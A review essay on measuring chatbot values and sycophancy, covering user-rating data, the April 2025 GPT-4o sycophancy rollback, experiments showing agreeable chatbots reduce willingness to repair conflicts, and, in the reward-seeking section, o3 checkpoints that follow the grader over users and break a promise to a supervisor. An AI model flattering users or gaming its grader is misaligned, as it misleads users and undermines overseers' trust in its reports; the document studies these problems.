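The goal of predicting a society's norms is easier to defend than the goal of endorsing them. A user who is about to meet their partner's conservative parents needs to know what the parents will think, and a model can predict this accurately without agreeing with them. For a model's own opinions, the developer needs a standard other than popularity, and public input can inform that standard without deciding it. In OpenAI's review, staff weighed people's rankings against risks that participants hadn't considered, such as mass political manipulation. That is reasonable, but it means the company decides when the public has overlooked something.

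### From answers to conduct

This matters less if a model's survey answers don't predict what it does. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard 40-item questionnaire about values, followed by dilemmas in which two of those values conflict. In one, a country plans a water project that would secure its dominance over the region but devastate ecosystems downstream. Each model answered 1,440 questions based on such dilemmas, and GPT-4o scored from 1 to 6 how strongly each reply expressed a value.

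The models' priorities changed when they moved from the questionnaire to the dilemmas. Relative to other values, conformity, meaning restraint from acts that would upset people or break social norms, fell in nine of the ten models, by an average of 0.99 points. Tradition rose in all ten, by 0.78. When the dilemmas had a deadline and did not allow compromise, conformity rose again in eight models and tradition fell in nine. Telling a model to argue as one of the people involved also moved its priorities in the expected direction for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

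A questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how a model will weigh values in a particular case. The study is less informative about which values matter most to a model in general, because the results depend on which values the dilemmas set against each other. Conformity was set only against independence, excitement and pleasure, and it might have done better against power. The replies are also only opinions about imaginary cases. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) came a little closer to measuring conduct by comparing the values models stated with the actions they chose. Agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo and reached 0.653 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, but both models are now old.

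Survey answers still have some value because people ask chatbots for their views on moral questions, and a survey shows what a chatbot is likely to say, at least when the question is worded the same way. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them, so the result may not hold for a differently worded question.

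Testing a model's stated views and its behavior on the same case avoids having to assume that they match. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asks a model which values it would encourage when advising a user, then has it write the advice, once immediately and once after reasoning in steps. Evaluators could do the same with norms. They could ask a model what Canadians think of questions about money, ask what the model itself thinks of such questions, and then have it talk to a Canadian about their new job to see whether it asks about their salary.

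## Ratings and usage data from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can study millions of real conversations instead of staging them. They can also see whether users give a reply a thumbs up or down, which of two replies they pick, what they type next and whether they come back. Each of these signals has more than one possible explanation.

| Signal | Favourable or obvious reading | Another reading |
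|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The reply helped | The reply was friendly, or the person was signing off |
| Thumbs-down | The reply was bad | The model rightly refused or disagreed |
| Choice between two replies | One suits the person better | One looks better at a glance |
| Long conversation | The person is absorbed | The person is confused |
| Return visit | The chatbot is useful | The person has come to depend on it |
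| "Thank you" | The person is satisfied | The person is polite |

Clicks are also rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The low rate would matter less if the people who click were typical of all users. Suppose a reply satisfies 900 of 1,000 people, 1% of the satisfied click thumbs-up, and 4% of the dissatisfied click thumbs-down. The company sees nine thumbs up and four down, or 69% approval, although 90% were satisfied. If a friendlier sign-off then prompts 2% of the satisfied to click, the number of thumbs up doubles even though nobody is happier.

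Return visits take weeks to measure, so companies look for early signs of them. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearted messages on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of that user being active in the second week. But 10 points is 100 times the average share of 0.1%, and enthusiastic people may both click more and return more.

### Estimating satisfaction from what people type

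Users show whether they are satisfied in their messages more often than they click a rating button. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations for remarks such as "thank you" or "revise it", and found feedback in about 12.8% of them. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found usable sentiment in about 8% of interactions with a coding assistant, over 13 times the rate of explicit feedback.

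A method called SPUR turns such remarks into a score. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 conversations that users had marked with a thumb, and asked for up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each. GPT-4 then condensed these into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For a new conversation, it decides whether each sign is present and, if so, rates from 1 to 10 how much it probably affected the user. The score is

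satisfaction = sum of the ten positive ratings − sum of the ten negative ratings.

If a user corrects a mistake (4) and later thanks the chatbot warmly (7), the conversation scores 7 − 4 = 3 on a scale from −100 to 100.

Lin and colleagues built the list of signs from about 400 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and tested it on tens of thousands of others. It correctly predicted whether users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down 77.2% of the time, with an F1 of 75.4 out of 100, weighted by how common each rating was. An existing reward model had an F1 of 52.7, so a reward model's score is a poor substitute for user satisfaction. But two other methods were right about 70% of the time with an F1 of about 58, the same results as always guessing the more common rating if it made up 70% of the data. SPUR may therefore be only about seven percentage points more accurate than always guessing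 that rating.

That test also covers only people who clicked. Lin and colleagues ran simpler classifiers on a week of Copilot traffic and found that thumbs ratings leaned positive while written feedback leaned negative. A company that counts only clicks will therefore see a more positive response than one that reads the messages.

Predicting what a person thought of a single reply is much harder. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies that 90 Chinese users had scored from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts, trips or study. A SPUR-style method correlated at only 0.13 with the users' scores, partly because it gave yes-or-no verdicts. The best method, which gave an LLM judge a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations, reached 0.36. Reusing a score from the user's history reached 0.33, so much of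 the judge's success may come from knowing which users rate generously.

Alibaba's results look far better. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts satisfaction from a language model's internal activations, and its scores agree with human labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. Those labels came from experts applying a rubric that a language model had drafted from extreme cases. It is evidently easier to predict how experts will apply a rubric than how a particular user felt. Alibaba uses these scores in A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version of a product to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

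### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind of evidence involved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to memory, newer data and greater use of feedback, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had often found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also reward agreement, so a thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean the reply was good.

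Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The finished model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality. But none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy, so the good results did not rule it out.

OpenAI next ran a small A/B test. The users in it seemed to like the model, and probably did, but OpenAI mistakenly concluded that the model was good for them. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies, and usage, so this one wasn't an independent check on a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. An average over all users could also hide a few people whose anger or rash plans the model was encouraging. In an earlier statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI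 said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway, because its test results were good and the objections were subjective. Those results were precise but measured other things, so they shouldn't have outweighed the testers' vague impression, which was the only evidence relevant to sycophancy.

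The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, offer volunteers an early trial and announce even subtle updates. It has since published system cards (reports on a model's testing and risks) for changes to everyday ChatGPT. One of these, *GPT-5.6* (2026), accompanied new default models that August. Letting a qualitative concern stop a launch is probably the most useful of these changes, although it depends on somebody noticing the problem in time.

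OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B test and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the other changes. The case is good evidence that a bad model can get favourable user data, but weaker evidence that the ratings made the model bad.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of such a reward much better. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million chatbot messages to predict which would get a heart. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

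| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version increased hearts from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The increase is real, but hearts don't show what people thought of the other 99.9% of replies. The smaller increase is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19% even when Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent, although one keen user can give many hearts.

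Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The two trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Arena voters would also slightly favour this change.

Users often give a heart as they leave, and the model learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio held, the extra goodbyes would have raised hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% increase must come from something else, probably the cheerful tone.

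Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The model also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts, but more hearts no longer meant more helpful responses. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. They recommend using it only alongside other checks.

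### Complaints about GPT-5 and measures of reliance

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the old model had been warmer and more personal, according to Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, with a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users and began making GPT-5 warmer.

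Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He added that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep old models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. Users' complaints about losing GPT-4o are strong evidence that tone matters a great deal to some people. They don't show how many people felt this way, because users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to post. Usage is also ambiguous, because people who depended on a model would keep using it whether or not it was good for them.

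The complaints also don't separate warmth from flattery. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company finally withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Lawsuits over self-harm and delusions had named the model, though other users said it had helped them.

OpenAI now tests for *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. An addendum to GPT-5's system card describes the test, in which language models check whether replies break OpenAI's emotional reliance policies. OpenAI used it to compare ChatGPT's default models of August 15 and October 3, 2025. The test grades text as pass or fail, much like a refusal test. It doesn't follow users, so a model could pass every item and still have users who depend on it.

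### Personal guidance from Claude

Companies can also examine real conversations without relying on ratings. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An automatic classifier then picked out some 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of them.

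To protect privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations for sycophancy, while people checked a small subset that users had agreed to share. The grader looked at whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under challenge, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up only 12% of the total but, at these rates, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

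Anthropic suggests that pressure from users partly explains why Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. People pushed back in 21% of these conversations and 15% of others, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But at those rates, the extra pushback would account for only about half a point of the 16-point gap in sycophancy between relationship conversations and the average. Hearing only one side of a dispute, which Anthropic also mentions, may matter more.

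The spirituality figure is harder to interpret. A grader checking for frank disagreement might label a reply sycophantic because it answers a believer within their own faith, even though the believer may reasonably want that. The grader is also a Claude model judging other Claude models, so it may apply the same standard they do for what counts as a proportionate reply.

Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write synthetic relationship conversations for training its next models. It then tested each new model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy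 but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The test used conversations in which older models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. The test does measure something that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't, since users might have liked the sycophantic replies. Anthropic has also begun to monitor honesty and respect for users' autonomy in its system cards.

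### When a model learns what the grader rewards

Meta's chatbot learned a narrow trick for earning hearts. Training could also teach a model a more general tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a program that runs its code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

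The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore created conflicts between the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Either style works equally well in the code. They then gave both copies coding tasks and calculated

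gap = share using single marks when the grader prefers them − share using single marks when users prefer them.

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader, and a negative one that it follows users. (The main results express the shares as log-odds, so that a change from 90% to 99% isn't treated as small.)

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run without safety training. Averaged over three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set these three against one another.

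They also tested honesty, this time with the grader and OpenAI's leadership in conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

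The late version was more honest than the early one when its documents said honesty earned the reward, and much less honest otherwise. An evaluator who saw only the 9% would think training had made the model more trustworthy.

The comparison with users is the least certain part. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on other models that they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but on three of four sets of tasks, the results for the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. Even if the method favours the grader, a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

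These were unreleased versions of a model trained on feedback from graders of its work, not on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so applying the result to chatbots is an inference. If a model trained on ratings did learn to pursue them, it would help people when they could recognise good help and flatter them when they couldn't, and its ratings would rise in both cases. It might also pass a sycophancy test by recognising the test and giving the reply the evaluators wanted.

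The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a much simpler example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late version of o3 works this out and answers 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this behavior occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

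### Real users, private data

Deployment data covers people with real problems who may return to the same chatbot for months, whereas most laboratory raters judge one reply about an assigned topic. Deployment datasets can also be large enough to study uncommon situations. Anthropic compared nine kinds of guidance across 38,000 conversations, while AttuneBench has 200 conversations in total. A/B tests assign versions at random, so they can show that a change of tone caused a change in what users did.

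But only the company can run that test, and it decides what to measure and publish. Meta removed the numbers from its chart of predicted and actual hearts. Microsoft reported its thumbs ratings and written feedback only relative to each other, and let only the researchers who analysed the conversations see them. Outsiders can't check how much the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, or whether some groups disliked it.

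Companies could reduce the bias from self-selected feedback by surveying a random sample of users, including people who never rate responses. Asking them again weeks later would show whether they still thought the advice was good. Anthropic similarly suggests interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance, because transcripts don't show whether they followed it or whom they would have asked instead.

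## Experiments on agreeable models and the people who use them

Deployment data can show that people liked a flattering model, but it rarely shows what happened to them afterwards. Experiments can measure both by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable chatbot, asking them to rate it, and checking how the conversation affected them. If people give higher ratings to chatbots that benefit them, the higher-rated chatbot should also have better effects.

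Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They study *social sycophancy*, in which a model excessively affirms users, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model agrees with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France, but a model can be socially sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user and still says what they probably hoped to hear.

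### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues measure social sycophancy with the action endorsement rate:

rate = replies that explicitly affirm the user's action / (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly don't).

GPT-4o labelled the replies. The formula leaves out replies that take no explicit position, such as those that only answer the question. In the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), two trained annotators couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.31 with all four labels and 0.67 with only the two explicit ones.

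The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Number | People's rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts where the community blamed the writer | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

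According to the version published in *Science*, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, where the text gives the gap as 48%, people affirmed users' actions 39.1% of the time and models averaged 87.4%, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have brought the models only to about 58%.

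The gap also depends heavily on the denominator. On the advice requests, the formula excludes 68.5% of people's replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. With every reply included, the preprint's counts imply that models explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 25% of replies and people in about 12%, and that two small open models did so no more often than people. But people explicitly disapproved in 19% of their replies and models in only about 3%. The 48-point gap is therefore due at least as much to how rarely models disapproved as to how often they endorsed.

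The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The top reply blamed them because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". In cases where the community blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

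That figure is less striking because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would have sided with the writer half the time. To show a bias towards the user, an evaluator would also need to know how often the same models clear writers whom the community cleared. When Cheng and colleagues let the models answer freely, the endorsement rate was 56%.

On the potentially harmful statements, the rates ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of these statements are hard to judge because they are single sentences taken from longer posts. For example, one user wrote that since they don't have to do anything, they won't. GPT-5 called this "a powerful realization", which might be bad for someone avoiding paying rent but good for someone who never takes a day off.

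### Arguing with a partner, discussing it with a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts posted on Reddit, where the community had blamed the writer, and read a reply that sided with either the writer or the community. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as not inviting a sibling to a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

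Both chatbots in the third experiment were versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathic.

| Effect of the agreeable reply, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
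|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The agreeable replies got better ratings in all three experiments and left people less willing to make amends. The effects on people's judgment were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because participants already had firm opinions about their own conflicts. The 95% interval for the effect on willingness to make amends runs from −0.75 to −0.22. Cheng and colleagues describe the effect as a 10% reduction, which implies a fall from about 4.9 to 4.4, so the average participant still leaned towards making amends.

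Participants with imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. Writing to an imaginary person differs from apologising to a real one, but it is closer to real behaviour than a rating is.

The first experiment also tested warmth separately from agreement, with each reply written in both a neutral style and the style of a close friend. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Criticism can therefore be warm without losing its effect, although the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer make more factual errors.

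As in the earlier studies of labels, participants in the second experiment rated replies higher when the researchers said that a person had written them. But the agreeable replies changed participants' judgment about as much under either label, so trusting an AI less evidently doesn't make its flattery less effective.

Participants also didn't seem to notice that the agreeable chatbot was taking their side. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, 7% of the people who used it described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% for the critical chatbot. Fewer than 10% of the agreeable chatbot's replies suggested considering the other person's perspective.

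### Compared with what?

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that these experiments compare a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to condemn the user, rather than with what people would otherwise have done. Many would have talked to a partner or friend, who might have been just as agreeable. The 48-point gap has a similar limitation, because the human advice came from newspaper columnists and strangers on Reddit, who had no friendship to protect.

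The objection is sound. The 1.03-point difference could have arisen because one chatbot made people surer of themselves, because the other made them doubt themselves, or both. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval, but a group that talked to no chatbot would have avoided that problem.

It is also unclear whether the people in the live chat were wrong to become confident. The researchers asked for low-stakes conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, and nobody judged who was at fault. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot gave them the worse advice.

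The verdicts on the imagined conflicts come from Reddit. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they checked their comparison of models against the judgments of online crowdworkers, so the comparison doesn't depend on one forum's peculiarities. But a majority can still be wrong, and the verdicts and the participants probably reflect American norms. People elsewhere may expect more deference to family or less frankness.

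The ratings need the same scrutiny before they can be used to judge whether ratings track benefit. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot to one that called their conduct morally unacceptable, which doesn't show that they would prefer it to a fair-minded one. The reported increase of 9% was also small given that alternative, and it implies that people rated the quality of the condemning chatbot's replies at about 5 out of 7. People can evidently value criticism from a polite chatbot, even if they value support slightly more.

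### Adding an ordinary chatbot

Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart that appeared online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour and no instruction to take a side.

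People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign that they were more mentally engaged. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

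This makes it less likely that the agreeable chatbot was unrealistically extreme. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue conversations from their live chat, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the version instructed to be agreeable. But three equal groups would have had 146 people each, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about a third of a standard deviation between the default and validating chatbots.

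The study gives stronger evidence that people prefer being validated than that they benefit from being challenged. Participants felt they had learned more when challenged, but the study didn't test what they had learned or whether they made better decisions. Someone who has just defended their position for ten minutes may write more because they are annoyed. Still, the result suggests that people can recognise that one conversation is useful and enjoy another more. An evaluator who asked only whether people would use the chatbot again would choose the validating one, but asking what they had learned might favour the challenging one.

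### Three weeks of conversation

Each of these participants had only one conversation, and the effects might fade, or people might tire of constant approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants in total, including a three-week study with a sample chosen to match the US population. Over the three weeks, users of sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

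Participants who could choose between response styles mostly chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel most understood and not because they thought its advice was better. This is stronger evidence of a preference than Cheng and colleagues' ratings, since participants weren't limited to a chatbot that approved of them and one that condemned them. So perceived empathy scores can accurately measure how understood people feel and still be higher for the chatbot that leaves them less satisfied with their friends.

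Companion apps offer a different test because people use them mainly for company. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyses 36,027 conversational turns by 52 people who used the companion app Replika during a 21-day randomised trial. It codes the users' messages using 28 categories and the chatbot's using 16, and compares the codes with participants' reports of their wellbeing and how they liked the chatbot.

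Preference and wellbeing were uncorrelated. People who liked the chatbot more tended to treat it as a closer companion and praise it, but they also expressed more emotional distress, criticised themselves more and returned more often to the same negative thoughts. A largely separate set of signs of distress was associated with declines in self-esteem and social health and with worsening loneliness.

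In the Science experiments, the better-liked chatbot had the worse effect, whereas in the Replika data, how much people liked the chatbot did not predict whether they benefited. The Replika finding is weaker, and a sample of 52 people is too small to establish it firmly. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from about -0.27 to 0.27, so a modest link between liking and benefit remains possible. With 44 categories and several outcomes, some of the links to particular behaviours are probably due to chance.

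The thesis also applies OpenAI's evaluation based on its Model Spec to 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis. The evaluation reliably caught replies that mishandled the crisis, but was inconsistent about less acute distress and almost never flagged sycophancy. The thesis favours the explanation that the evaluation missed sycophancy over the possibility that Replika was rarely sycophantic on those days. Judging replies one at a time would make a gradual pattern of excessive agreement easy to miss.

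### From ratings to training data

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for immediate satisfaction have probably made their models more sycophantic. Their experiments support one step of that argument by showing that people rate agreeable replies higher. The published interval for the live chat implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes would score the agreeable reply a little under 0.4 higher, close to the gap for the warm reply to the nervous speaker. Training could then make the model much more agreeable than any one rater intended.

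But the annotators who produce preference data usually compare two replies side by side and may have no personal stake in the conflict, which should make flattery easier to notice. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that unjustified agreement on moral and interpersonal matters won votes on Arena but not from recruited annotators. Preference data can therefore reward flattery, but it does not always do so.

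Some more direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which Lee summarises. Both people and reward models more often chose answers that matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising a model for the reward model's scores sometimes made it less accurate. OpenAI also partly blames user ratings in its account of the GPT-4o update.

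The high endorsement rates of current chatbots are weaker evidence, because instructions to be supportive, or training that discourages harsh language, could also make a model reluctant to criticise. The default chatbot's resemblance to the validating one doesn't show what made it agreeable, though Hall and Hart lean towards the view that people's taste for validation did. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on ratings from different people, such as users with their own conflicts and outside annotators, and compare how often each copy sides with the user.

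### When agreement is the right answer

Sometimes the user was right, or needs comfort before anything else. If someone asks whether they were selfish to leave a partner who hit them, a chatbot should tell them they weren't. The action endorsement rate would still count this as an affirmation, because on advice requests it doesn't measure whether the user's action deserved approval.

The measure of willingness to repair has the same weakness. Participants rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change aspects of themselves to prevent a repeat. A lower score is bad if the participant was careless with a friend, but good if they compulsively apologise for other people's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues avoided serious cases, such as physical abuse, in the live chat, so their results shouldn't guide a chatbot's replies to victims in such cases.

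Psychiatric Times (2026) distinguishes between validating an emotion and validating the belief attached to it. If someone says their friends' silence proves everyone hates them, a skilled therapist would accept the hurt and gently question the conclusion. The commentary argues that chatbots often validate both, which can be dangerous for people with suicidal or paranoid thoughts.

Developers can apparently change this fairly easily. Lee also reports that researchers at Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed the delusion by 73.8%. But that figure would count a cold dismissal as a success, so the test would also need to check whether the replies still acknowledged the person's feelings. The test also involved no real patients.

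### Measures to put beside approval

It would be useful to measure later behaviour as well as ratings. In a study of conflicts, researchers could contact participants after two weeks and ask whether they had apologised and were speaking to the other person again. With consent, they could ask the other person too, since someone who feels entirely in the right may not know that the friendship has cooled. To answer Tappin's objection, the study should include people who use an ordinary chatbot, people who talk to a friend, and people who do neither.

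Researchers can test learning without relying on how much people feel they learned. A participant could explain the other person's side of the conflict, and the other person could rate how accurate the explanation was. A chatbot that raised this rating would have helped even if the user still decided not to apologise.

Regret matters most when people act on the advice. Lee describes a Korean government survey in which 17.8% of the 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counselling, or about 80, said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. We would learn more from asking them months later whether they would decide the same way again than from their ratings of the original conversation. But a low rate of regret would be weaker evidence of good advice than a repaired friendship, because people tend to defend choices they can't reverse,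 and someone who never hears the other side may have no reason for regret.

Each of these measures could also impose the researcher's idea of a good outcome. One way to avoid that is to ask people before the conversation what they want from it, then check whether they got it. Someone might want to keep a friendship, understand why their sister is angry, or feel less alone that evening. People's aims may differ from their ratings. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey whose respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction from chatbots. If users ask for frankness beforehand but rate it poorly afterwards, the evaluator should report both answers, because a developer who sees only the ratings will train the model to be less frank.

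## Experiments that train models to be warmer

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, criticism had the same effect whether it was written in the style of a close friend or in a neutral style. The researchers held the content of the criticism fixed and changed only the style. A developer who trains a model to sound friendlier can't hold the content fixed, because the model writes new replies and the training may have changed what they say.

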